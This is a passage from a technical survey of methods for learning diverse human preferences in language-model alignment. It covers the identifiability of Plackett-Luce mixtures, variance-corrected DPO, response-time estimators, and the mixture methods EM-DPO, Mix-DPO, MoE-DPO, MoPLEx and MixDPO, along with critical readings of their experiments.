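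A mixture model doesn't require working out each person's weights, though. If there are only a few types, people of the same type can supply each other's missing answers. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods that learn mixtures from a few comparisons known to come from the same type, provided the data meet further conditions.

### The limit on ranking length

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, seem to contradict the result on three-way choices. They show that three responses can be too few for two types, even if each person ranks all three. In their example, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In an alternative population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only three of the four, the two populations look identical:

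| Responses shown | Original population | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC and BAC | ABC and BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD and BAD | ABD and BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD and ADC | ADC and ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD and BDC | BDC and BCD |

The shorter rankings show that half the people prefer A to B and that half prefer C to D, but only a ranking of all four shows whether these are the same people. The match is exact for people who never make errors, which is the limiting case of the Plackett-Luce model as reward gaps become very large.

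A mixture of k Plackett-Luce types is not identifiable from rankings of m responses if m ≤ 2k − 1. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three types need at least six. Li and colleagues adapted this result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proved it for a fixed set of m alternatives with unrestricted rewards.

Their construction uses types that single out one response and treat all the others alike. Here are two populations of this kind, with three responses:

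| | Share of population | Reward of the special response, relative to the others | Chance of ranking it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% | 0.29 | 40% |
| | 30% | 2.08 | 80% |
| Population 2 | 20% | −0.69 | 20% |
| | 80% | 1.10 | 60% |

Both populations rank the special response first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and third 18.7%. Wherever it ranks, the other two responses are equally likely to come in either order. Each ranking of the three responses is therefore as common in one population as in the other, even though a fifth of Population 2 dislikes the special response and nobody in Population 1 does.

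To see that this always works, take 2k different types that single out the same response. Each type is fully described by m numbers, the chances that this response lands in each position. If m is less than 2k, these lists of numbers can't be linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side gives two mixtures that produce each ranking with the same probability. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that exactly k types end up on each side.

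Like the mirror-image argument, this shows only that some mixtures are impossible to recover. Zhao and colleagues also prove that full rankings of m responses, where m is at least six, can identify almost every mixture of up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types. With ten responses that is 24 types, although some mixtures of just six types cannot be recovered. The researchers still advise caution about reading meaning into fitted types. An earlier study fitted four types to Irish election ballots with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Five candidates are too few to guarantee recovery of every four-type mixture, or even almost every one, so a different set of blocs might explain the ballots equally well.

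Li and colleagues try to get around the limit without asking people for longer rankings. The base model generates extra responses, which they place below the ones people ranked to form a longer ranking. They state that k types are then identifiable if people ranked at least two responses and the model generated at least k, with different scores within each type.

This guarantee is wrong as stated. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) had already shown that rankings of only the top two responses can't always identify two types, however many other responses there are. Suppose there are four responses, one of which is special. In one population, 72% of people rank the special response first with probability 40%, and 28% do so with probability 80%. In another, 22% rank it first with probability 20%, and 78% do so with probability 60%.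 Both populations rank it first 51.2% of the time and second 26.4% of the time, and treat the other three alike. If the generated pair is the special response and one other, all the guarantee's conditions hold, but each top-two ranking is equally common in both populations.

Another, simpler reason for doubt is that people never judge the generated responses, so any new information has to come from the assumption that people would have ranked those responses last. When Li and colleagues checked this assumption with trained ranking models, just over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones.

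### Why three responses can be both enough and too few

The theorem from Fox and colleagues and the limit on ranking length make different assumptions about rewards. The theorem assumes that a person's weights stay the same while the features of the responses vary, so each new set of three responses gives another equation in the same weights. The limit on ranking length allows any response to have any reward, so we can't use people's choices in one set to infer their choices in another.

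The two populations in the table above illustrate the difference. Suppose that the special response contains one joke, the other two contain none, and each person's reward is a personal weight multiplied by the number of jokes. Rankings of these three responses can't distinguish the populations. If the special response is replaced with one that contains two jokes, all the reward gaps double, and the new response is the first choice of 62.0% of people in Population 1 and 67.7% in Population 2. A single choice among three is now enough to distinguish the populations, because the linear assumption connects people's reactions to one joke and to two.

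Zhao and Xia prove that two types are always identifiable, even without shared features, if a developer asks some people to choose from two responses, some from three and some from four. The table summarises the results for two types. "Almost always" means generic identifiability.

| What each person does | Rewards | Are two types identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two | Unrestricted | Almost always, with at least five shared responses |
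| Picks one of three | Unrestricted | Almost always, with at least four shared responses |
| Picks one of two, three or four | Unrestricted | Always, with at least four shared responses |
| Ranks four | Unrestricted | Always |
| Picks one of three | Linear in shared features that vary | Always, under the conditions of the theorem |

Language models fall between the two assumptions. The same network scores responses to every prompt, so what it learns from one set of responses carries over to others, which makes the assumption of unrestricted rewards too pessimistic. But nobody knows the relevant features in advance, and the network's scores aren't linear in any simple list of them. Li and colleagues analyse the scores of a given set of responses, not the network's parameters.

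Their synthetic experiment gives some evidence about what happens in practice. Each response was a list of numbers, one for each type of person, and each type ranked responses by its own number. They trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on the rankings and checked how often it assigned a ranking to the right type. With three or four types and only two responses per ranking, the model was about as accurate as random guessing, even after training on 100,000 rankings. It was more accurate when each ranking included more responses.

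The failure is partly because it is hard to tell from one comparison who made it. But if the numbers were independent, someone who knew the three types perfectly could identify which type made a comparison about 58% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. The types in this experiment also rank by shared features and aren't mirror images of each other, so neither impossibility proof rules out recovering them. The failure may have as much to do with fitting the model as with identifiability.

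### What anonymous votes hide about the average

A developer who wants one policy for everyone may need only the average rewards, not the types. Anonymous comparisons don't reliably reveal those averages either. In the population with an offended minority, y₁ has the higher average reward but y₂ wins 56% of comparisons. If everyone instead gave y₂ a reward 0.24 higher than y₁, y₂ would still win 56%, but it would also have the higher average reward.

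No algorithm can be guaranteed to rank responses by average reward any better than chance if the number of comparisons it needs depends only on the average rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any number of responses and any model in which the chance of choosing one response over another changes continuously with the gap between their rewards. Earlier researchers had proved it for people who never make errors and for the Bradley-Terry model.

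One proof works by diluting the population. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100, shrink these people to 1% of the population, and make the other 99% indifferent, the average rewards don't change. But a response that everyone preferred, by 1 on average, now wins only about 50.5% of comparisons. With a factor of 1,000, it wins 50.05%. As the factor grows, the data approach coin flips, whatever the average rewards were. An algorithm that beat chance for every population would have to do so on coin flips too. It would then give every possible ranking more than an equal share of the probability, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than one.

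The same dilution would push choices among three responses towards one third each. The theorem from Fox and colleagues still holds because identifiability assumes unlimited data, but the number of people needed can grow without bound as strong opinions become rarer and more extreme.

Anonymous comparisons also hide how much people disagree. The two populations both choose y₂ 56% of the time, but the variance of the reward gap is 10.9 in the one with the offended minority and zero in the other. Shirali and colleagues show that no M-estimator can recover this variance from anonymous data. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a sum of losses over data points, as most machine learning methods do. With unlimited data, the only thing about people that affects this sum is the average chance of each choice, which can be the same in populations with very different variances.

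### Two labels from one person

The variance becomes visible if the dataset links just two comparisons made by the same person. Suppose people could answer the same question twice, independently. Their two answers would match half the time in an indifferent population and 79% of the time in a population split evenly between gaps of 2 and −2, although the overall vote is 50–50 in both.

Shirali and colleagues turn this into a method. They train a joint model on pairs of comparisons by the same person, to predict the chance that the person picks the second response in both. Let p be a given person's chance of preferring y₂ to y₁. Applying the joint model to this comparison twice gives J₁, the average of p² over the population. Reversing the order of the responses in one of the two copies gives J₂, the average of p(1 − p). The sum J₁ + J₂ is the average of p, so the variance of p is J₁ − (J₁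 + J₂)². Dividing by the square of the logistic function's slope converts this into an estimate of V, the variance of the reward gap:

V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(h)²

where h is the average reward gap. Nobody actually has to answer the same question twice, but the joint model then has to generalise from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones.

The estimate of V goes into a correction to DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the share of people who prefer y₂ as σ(h), as if everyone had the average gap. First-order corrected DPO adds a term for disagreement:

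σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

Here h is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory gives α = 1, and setting α = 0 recovers ordinary DPO. When h is positive, σ″(h) is negative, which matches the effect of disagreement: the vote is closer to even than it would be if everyone had the average gap.

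For example, if half the people have a gap of 2 and half have no preference, the average gap is 1 and y₂ wins 69% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO estimates a gap of 0.80 from these comparisons. The corrected version, with V set to its true value of 1, estimates 1.03.

The approximation gets worse as disagreement grows. If people are evenly split between gaps of 1 and −1, the formula gives a variance of 0.85 when the true variance is 1. For gaps of 2 and −2 it gives 2.3 instead of 4, and for 5 and −5 it gives 3.9 instead of 25. Large variances can also make the corrected "probability" negative. With h = 1 and V = 25, it is −0.4, so Shirali and colleagues have to set a minimum value before taking the logarithm.

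The method helped in the circle simulation, where DPO had preferred the centre. With α = 1, the policy preferred the two outer favourites instead, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy. The simulation had abundant data and simple rewards, so it shows that the correction can work but not how well it would work on a real dataset. If a developer can collect a label from every type on every comparison, a different loss avoids the approximation.

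### Response times

Response times can help estimate the average preference without linking any labels to each other. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times contain information about preference strength that the choices alone don't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this idea to build an estimator that needs only one anonymous choice per person.

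It assumes that people decide according to the drift-diffusion model, widely used in psychology. Evidence builds up as a random walk with a steady drift v, equal to the difference in utility between the two responses. The person picks the first response if the walk reaches a boundary b, and the second if it reaches −b. If we ignore how long decisions take, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, where the probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv).

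The estimator codes each choice as z = 1 or z = −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the time t, and averages over everyone:

average of z · w_b(t)

Here w_b is a function of time, unrelated to the weights w on features. It makes the expected value of z · w_b(t) for a person with drift v exactly v, so averaging over people gives the average drift, whatever the mix of preferences. Averaging the choices alone doesn't give the average drift, because the expected value of z is tanh(bv), which flattens out for strong preferences as the logistic function does.

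The weight drops steeply the longer a person takes to choose. If b is 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of about 9, one made after 0.5 units has a weight of about 1, and one made after 2 units has almost none. In the earlier example, the few people who found y₂ offensive would reject it quickly, so their votes would count for much more than the majority's lukewarm votes.

The boundary b is normally unknown, but it can be estimated from the same data. The fastest responses are the most useful for this, since how rare they are depends mainly on how far the walk has to travel. The estimator computes the average of exp(−λt), written L(λ), for a large λ that picks out these responses, and again for 4λ. The estimate of b is

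[log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

Using two values of λ cancels the largest source of bias. With this estimate of b, the average drift converges to the correct value as the number of people grows, provided λ grows slowly enough. If rewards are linear in known features, regressing the weighted choices on the feature differences gives the population's average weights for all responses at once.

Besides the drift-diffusion model itself, the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. Otherwise a careful person with strong views could look like someone who barely cares. The method also assumes that preferences aren't too extreme and that the recorded time measures the decision. The last assumption is a serious requirement for chatbot responses, because much of the time goes into reading them, and a 356-word answer takes longer to read than a 53-word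 one. The paper discusses how to adjust for time not spent deciding and for differences in caution.

In simulations that followed the model, the error of the response-time estimator kept shrinking with more data, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. The paper's only test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted separately to each participant's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to that target, against about 0.994 for Bradley-Terry, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Both estimates were close to the target, and the problem had only two features. Nobody has yet been able to run the same test on standard language model datasets because they don't record response times, although an annotation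 website could easily start recording them.

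## Mixture models with one policy for each type of person

A developer who plans to serve everyone the same policy needs to know only the average preference, but one who is willing to train several policies can give each annotator type its own. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likens this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. However, the types are hidden. To train a policy for readers who prefer brief answers, the developer needs to know who those readers are, and the natural way to find them is with a policy that already predicts their choices. Mixture methods start from a rough guess and alternate between improving their estimates of the types and improving the policies. Most of these methods have recovered the types poorly in tests. One recent method does much better, although the design of one test dataset probably helped it.

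### How EM-DPO works

Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for data with hidden groups. Their method, EM-DPO, has five steps:

1. Make K copies of the reference policy, one for each assumed type, and give all types equal shares of the population.
2. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each type from how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices.
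3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Train each copy with DPO on the whole dataset, weighting every comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

Step 2 is an application of Bayes' rule. If type k has share s_k, and its copy gives an annotator's choices the probabilities P_k(1), P_k(2) and so on, then the annotator belongs to type k with probability

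q_k = s_k · P_k(1) · P_k(2) · … / (the sum of the same product over all types)

The probabilities are calculated from the copies' implicit rewards, with the Bradley-Terry formula for a choice between two responses and the Plackett-Luce formula for a choice among three or more. No step needs a separate reward model.

Suppose two types have equal shares and an annotator has made three choices. The first copy gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second copy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.336/(0.336 + 0.06), or about 0.85. In step 4, all three comparisons get a weight of 0.85 in training the first copy and 0.15 in training the second.

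The estimate depends heavily on how many choices the annotator has made. The first choice alone would give a probability of 0.67. The estimate also depends on each type's share of the population. If the first type made up only 20%, the same three choices would give 0.58.

Some earlier methods assign each annotator entirely to the most likely type. With fractional weights, an annotator whose type is unclear contributes partly to several policies instead of counting fully towards one that may be wrong for them.

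### How well EM-DPO recovers types

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who chose between short descriptions of behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". Each person had one of three personalities. The first group, 30% of the people, liked descriptions that suggest openness and extraversion and disliked ones that suggest neuroticism. The second group, also 30%, had the opposite tastes. The third group, the remaining 40%, liked descriptions that suggest conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each person made one choice, from two descriptions in one version of the dataset and from three in the other.

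The table shows how often the trained policies favoured the description that people of each personality had chosen. The simple clustering baseline uses K-means, a standard algorithm, to group people by the text they preferred, then trains one DPO policy for each cluster. When a method produced several policies, the table shows the score of the policy that suited each personality best.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
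|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Simple clustering, choices among three | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple clustering, choices between two | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Plain DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

On the opposed pair, choices among three have only a small advantage. Even with them, EM-DPO closes only about a quarter of the gap between plain DPO and DPO with known types. Chidambaram and colleagues list 256 evaluation examples, which implies a standard error of about three percentage points on each accuracy. Many of the differences in the table could therefore be noise.

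Plain DPO did better on the third personality than every method except DPO with known types. This is probably because the two opposed personalities are equally common and have exactly opposite preferences, so their votes cancel out on every pair. Any variation in the pooled votes then comes from the third personality, and a single policy trained on them learns that personality's preferences. Splitting the data among several policies can only weaken this signal.

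In another experiment, simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan answered opinion-poll questions according to the real distribution of answers in their country. Each of the 1,500 people in the training data answered 32 questions, which gives EM-DPO far more evidence about each person's type. Yet accuracy hardly differed between methods. Averaged over the four countries, it was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for plain DPO and 74.0% for DPO with known countries. Plain DPO was the most accurate of the three for Mexico.

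EM-DPO had much larger preference margins, meaning wider gaps in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers. Its margins exceeded even those of the policies trained with known countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues read as a sign that EM-DPO found structure within countries. But a policy can also widen its margins by becoming more confident, without ordering more pairs correctly, and the accuracies suggest that this happened here.

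### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) also trains several policies with DPO, but it estimates a type for each comparison instead of each person. (Mix-DPO, with a hyphen, is unrelated to MixDPO, which treats the strength of preference as random.) In the worked example, the three comparisons would get separate probabilities of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.67 for the first type, instead of a shared 0.85. Estimating a type for each comparison makes the method usable on datasets that don't record who made each choice, but when a dataset does record this, the method ignores the most useful evidence about types.

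The derivation starts from a variational bound, which is a lower limit on a quantity that is hard to maximise directly. Here the quantity is the log probability of a recorded choice under the whole mixture:

log P(choice) ≥ Σ q_k · log(s_k · P_k / q_k)

The sum runs over the types, and the inequality holds for any probabilities q_k that add up to one. For the first choice in the example, the shares are equal and the P_k are 0.8 and 0.4, so the mixture gives this choice a probability of 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51. If both q_k are 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.57. If they are the values from Bayes' rule, 0.67 and 0.33, it equals the logarithm. Training alternates between choosing the q_k that close the gap and changing the policies to raise the bound.

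EM-DPO can be derived from the same kind of bound by taking each person's choices together, so the methods differ less in practice than their names suggest. Bohne and colleagues assign each comparison separately, update everything on small random batches of data, and let the shares depend on the prompt.

In Mix-DPO, the shares are the same for every prompt. MoE-DPO (for "mixture of experts") adds a gating network, a small model that outputs a share for each policy by learning to predict the q_k from the prompt alone. This is useful after deployment, because EM-DPO can't identify which policy suits a new user until that user has made some choices. But if the gating network's only input is the prompt, two people who ask the same question get the same mixture of policies. Bohne and colleagues point out that the network could also take data about the user as input, although their experiments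 used only prompts.

### What Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO learned

Bohne and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Three scoring functions, one each for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar, stood in for the types of annotator. They trained either one network with three output layers, called heads, or three separate copies of the network.

The version with three heads scored higher than plain DPO on sentiment (0.654 vs. 0.610) and grammar (0.241 vs. 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 vs. 0.363). Keeping the shares fixed at one third gave nearly the same scores as learning them.

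The three copies scored 0.664 for sentiment and 0.350 for informativeness. Their grammar score is 0.465 in the main results but 0.232 in the appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, since the individual copies scored between 0.20 and 0.24.

The heads did not clearly divide the comparisons by scoring function, although Bohne and colleagues say that they specialised. For the comparisons that should have belonged to each head, the average probabilities barely moved from one third, to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The heads do differ in what they write, with one scoring 0.720 for sentiment and another 0.267 for grammar.

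The mathematics of the method gives one reason to expect weak specialisation. Bohne and colleagues define the reward of the whole mixture as

r = log Σ s_k · exp(r_k)

where r_k is the reward function for type k. They then derive a corrected reward for each policy to maximise, which is r_k − log(exp(r_k) / Σ s_j · exp(r_j)). This simplifies to r, so the corrected reward is the same for every policy. If the policies also share a reference policy, as the heads do, they all have the same optimum. Training may never reach that optimum, which leaves room for the differences between heads, but the objective itself does not favour specialists.

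To test MoE-DPO, Bohne and colleagues added Amazon book reviews to the film reviews and scored both for positive sentiment. Before the main training, the gating network correctly classified about 65% of prompts as film or book. When the gating network kept learning during the main training, sentiment scores were 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 under plain DPO. This is evidence that the method can adapt to different topics, but little evidence that it can adapt to people who want different answers to the same question.

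### How MoPLEx works

MoPLEx, by Li and colleagues, fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, one for each type of person, to whole rankings. Like Mix-DPO, it assigns each ranking to a type separately, even if the dataset records who made the ranking. It adds generated responses to the rankings before training and uses an approximation to reduce the computation that the longer rankings require.

The generated responses share the bottom of the human ranking, in no particular order. If someone ranked A above B and the model generates G, the ranking becomes A, B, G. The probability of this ranking under a type with rewards r is

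exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(G))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(G))]

With more generated responses, each denominator has more terms. MoPLEx alternates between estimating the type of each ranking and training one policy per type. EM-DPO does much the same, but estimates the type of each person.

Scoring 26 responses under 12 types takes 312 passes through the network for every prompt. MoPLEx computes exact scores for only a few randomly chosen responses, called anchors, and estimates the rest. It represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds how an anchor's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. It then extends that trend in a straight line to the other response:

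score(y) ≈ score(anchor) + gradient · (embedding(y) − embedding(anchor))

The final estimate is an average over the anchors. With six anchors, the number of full passes falls from 312 to 72.

Li and colleagues report errors below 5% for this approximation on the dataset they used for their main test, with models of up to 34 billion parameters. But this is an average squared relative error, so an error of 5% means that estimated scores are typically off by about 22%. For responses whose embeddings are very close to an anchor's, the squared error is 0.1%, which means scores are typically off by about 3%.

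### Can generated responses supply missing information?

The guarantee that extra responses make the types identifiable has a counterexample. A more basic problem is that the proof by Li and colleagues relies on how often generated responses come first or second in a ranking, but MoPLEx always puts them last when it builds its data.

More generally, the base model writes the same kinds of responses regardless of who ranked the originals, so two populations that produce identical rankings before the additions also produce identical rankings afterwards. The additions give no information about an annotator beyond what the original ranking contained. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly concludes that no training method can recover options that nobody asked people about.

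The generated responses can still change the estimates. Suppose that one type gives A, B and G rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and another type gives them 1, 0 and 0. Both types prefer A to B by a gap of 1, so a choice between A and B is no evidence for either type. MoPLEx then adds G at the bottom of the ranking, although the annotators expressed no view about it. An annotator who preferred A now belongs to the first type with probability 0.63, and one who preferred B with probability 0.58. Both estimates move towards the first type because it gives A and B higher rewards relative to G.

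If people really would rank the generated responses last, assuming so is a legitimate use of background knowledge and can rule out mixtures that predict otherwise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some generated responses may deserve a higher place and suggest averaging over all possible positions instead, though this takes more computation.

Extra responses also give each policy more examples of text to score below the responses that people ranked. This may improve the policy's predictions independently of identifiability, even if the types stay as uncertain as before.

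### How well MoPLEx recovers types

Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets, again using Qwen-3-0.6B. The first, UltraFeedback, ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The researchers treated each criterion as a type of person and kept only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings. They took pairwise comparisons from the second dataset, Persona, made by 12 synthetic people of different ages, sexes and races.

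In the table, type recovery is the percentage of test rankings that a method assigned to the right type, and ranking accuracy is the percentage of response pairs that the policies ordered correctly. LiPO is a version of DPO that trains one policy on whole rankings. MiCRo and MaxMin-RLHF are earlier mixture methods that use reward models.

| Method | Type recovery, UltraFeedback | Type recovery, Persona | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, Persona |
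|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | – | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The earlier mixtures appear to have done no better than random assignment on either dataset. The types a mixture method finds have no labels, so Li and colleagues matched them to the true types in whatever way gave the highest score. Before matching, random assignment is right 25% of the time with four types and 8% of the time with twelve. With twelve types and only 258 test rankings, matching would raise that 8% to roughly 18%, close to the 18% to 20% that the earlier mixtures scored. On Persona, these mixtures also predicted rankings less accurately than a single DPO policy did.

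MoPLEx recovered types far better on both datasets. However, its accuracy on the truthfulness rankings in UltraFeedback was 70.5%, lower than DPO's 72.2% and LiPO's 74.5%.

Its advantage was also smaller when the policies generated their own responses. A reward model trained on the true rankings for each criterion scored these responses higher than the top-ranked response in the dataset 58% of the time. That was seven percentage points more than for single policies, but only about four more than for the earlier mixtures, even though those had not identified the types.

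### Which parts of MoPLEx matter

Li and colleagues removed the components of MoPLEx one at a time and measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback:

| Version | Average ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Exact scores for all responses | 75.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons in place of rankings | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One policy in place of a mixture | 65.5% |

The mixture made the largest difference. The generated responses added about four points, and results varied by two or three points between runs. Even without generated responses, MoPLEx was about 11 points more accurate than EM-DPO, so most of its lead over that method must come from something else. The researchers did not report type recovery for these reduced versions, so it is unclear how much the generated responses help to find the types.

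On Persona, longer rankings seemed to matter more. Accuracy was 59.6% when MoPLEx extended each pair to 12 responses, 65.1% with 20 and 76.4% with 26, and then levelled off. The way the dataset was made may explain why. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 synthetic people from US census data and used GPT-4 to produce their preferences. GPT-4 first answered each question without a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The dataset records the persona as preferring the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

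The preferred answer was therefore written for the type that MoPLEx has to identify. A rewrite for a retired churchgoer may mention faith or grandchildren, and a method could recognise the type from such details without learning anything from the choice. Adding two dozen generic answers for comparison would make those details stand out more. Ordinary preference datasets lack this clue because the responses people see don't depend on who they are. Persona also contains no direct conflicts like Ann and Ben's over the necklace answers, because each pair of answers belongs to one persona.

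The UltraFeedback result does not have this problem, since the same four responses appear in the rankings for every criterion. It is the stronger evidence that MoPLEx can separate types, but these types are four fixed criteria, not people.

A developer who knows who made each choice can improve type recovery more simply, by combining each person's comparisons to infer their type. MoPLEx treats each comparison as if it came from a different person. The training data from Persona contain about 160 comparisons per persona. If each one favoured the right type over another by odds of only 1.1 to 1, and the comparisons were independent, together they would favour it by millions to one.

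### Choosing the number of types

All these methods require the developer to choose the number of types in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest collecting many choices from a small, varied set of people and checking which number works best for them. In their experiments, accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of types grew. Preference margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four for both datasets. Four is the right number for the country data, but the personality data had only three types, so a number that works well for prediction doesn't necessarily match the number of kinds of people in a population.

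Li and colleagues found a clearer pattern on Persona, where the true number of types was 12. Ranking accuracy was 65.2% with four types, 69.6% with eight, 76.4% with 12 and 76.7% with 16. Accuracy was much lower with too few types but no lower with a few too many, which suggests that a developer should choose a generous number if the budget allows.

### Starting the procedure

The copies need to differ before EM can separate them. If all K copies start identical, each predicts every choice as well as the others do, so EM assigns every annotator to each type with probability 1/K. The copies then train on the same data with the same weights and stay identical, apart from random variation in training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using K-means clustering for the initial assignments. They suggest that annotators' demographics, or another language model's judgements, might give better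 initial assignments.

A good starting point matters because EM improves the solution it starts near and may never find the best one. When Li and colleagues ran EM-DPO with three random seeds, its accuracy on the helpfulness rankings had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for MaxMin-RLHF. Bohne and colleagues prove that their procedure converges under standard conditions, but only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and a set of identical policies can be such a point.

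Conversely, one policy may do better than the others early in training and be assigned most of the comparisons, leaving the others little to learn from. To prevent this, Bohne and colleagues recommend starting with penalties that keep the assignments spread out, then replacing them with penalties that encourage confident assignments.

### Cost

EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and its computing time grows at least as fast. Chidambaram and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on eight H100 processors, and one run of DPO took about 15 minutes. Four types and five rounds would take about five hours if each policy needed its own run in every round. That is practical for a model of this size but much less so for one a hundred times larger.

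The policies can share most of their parameters. Bohne and colleagues do this with heads, and Li and colleagues with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a common base model. In MoPLEx, four sets of adapters increase the number of parameters by 13.5%, and twelve sets by 40.5%. Training took about seven hours on one A6000 GPU, and generating the extra responses took just over an hour more.

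The approximation in MoPLEx saves memory and time, but it was less accurate when it saved the most. With six anchors, it used about half the memory and 60% of the time that exact computation needed. With two, it used a third of the memory and half the time, but its ranking accuracy on Persona was 63.8%, compared with 76.4% for six.

Sharing parameters does not solve the shortage of data for small groups. A type that makes up 5% of the annotators supplies only about 5% of the comparisons, and its policy has to learn everything distinctive about the group from those comparisons.

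### Do people fall into types?

In all these experiments, the researchers had built separate types into the data. Real populations may not divide so neatly. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend types as an approximation that psychologists and economists often use, and that is easier to interpret and needs less data.

The quality of the approximation depends on how many separate tastes matter. Suppose people differ only in how much they like long answers, and that this taste follows a normal distribution. Two well-placed types capture 64% of the variance, and four capture 88%. If people also differ in how much they like warmth, independently of length, capturing 64% of the variance in both tastes takes four types. With ten independent tastes, using two levels for each would take 1,024 types, and each type would need its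 own policy and enough annotators to train it.

Demographic groups may not be a good shortcut to identifying types of people either. Castricato and colleagues gave synthetic personas one extra attribute at a time, measured how much their choices changed, and found that no single attribute dominated. The result is only suggestive because a language model played the personas, but it is more consistent with many small differences adding up than with a few distinct camps.

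## Treating the strength of preference as a distribution

If people's preferences vary continuously, a developer can model the variation directly instead of dividing people into types. A simple way is to keep one policy and let only the strength of people's preference for better responses over worse ones vary. MixDPO does this with the mixed logit model from economics and needs no separate reward model. It raised win rates on some datasets and lowered them on others. It can't represent people who want opposite things, and the distribution of strengths it learns is hard to interpret.

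### Mixed logit

Economists call the logistic choice formula a logit model, and the Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options. Suppose commuters choose between routes. In a standard logit, each route has a utility of w · x plus random noise, where x lists features such as price and travel time, and w lists how much each feature matters. Everyone has the same w. In a mixed logit, w varies across the population, and the probability of a choice is the average of the logit probabilities:

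P(choice) = average over w of P(choice given w)

*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) traces the model to two papers from 1980. The mixtures in EM-DPO and MoPLEx are the special case where w can take only a few values, one for each hidden type in the population.

MixDPO corresponds to a much more restricted version, the scaled multinomial logit. Everyone has the same list of weights, multiplied by a personal positive number called the scale. A commuter with a scale of 2 cares twice as much about both price and time as one with a scale of 1, but both would pay the same amount to save ten minutes. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that a small scale means a person's choices depend heavily on factors outside the model, so the choices look more random.

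### From DPO to MixDPO

For a recorded choice, let Δ be the log probability ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). The usual derivation sets the scale of the noise in people's choices to one, which makes β the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that if the noise has some other scale, β is that weight divided by the noise scale. The developer chooses the penalty weight, but the noise scale depends on the people making the choices, so β varies if the noise scale does.

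Let p(β) be the distribution of β. The dataset records the choice but not the β behind it, so the probability of the choice is an average over all possible values. Putting this average in place of σ(βΔ) gives the MixDPO loss:

−log E[σ(βΔ)], with β drawn from p(β)

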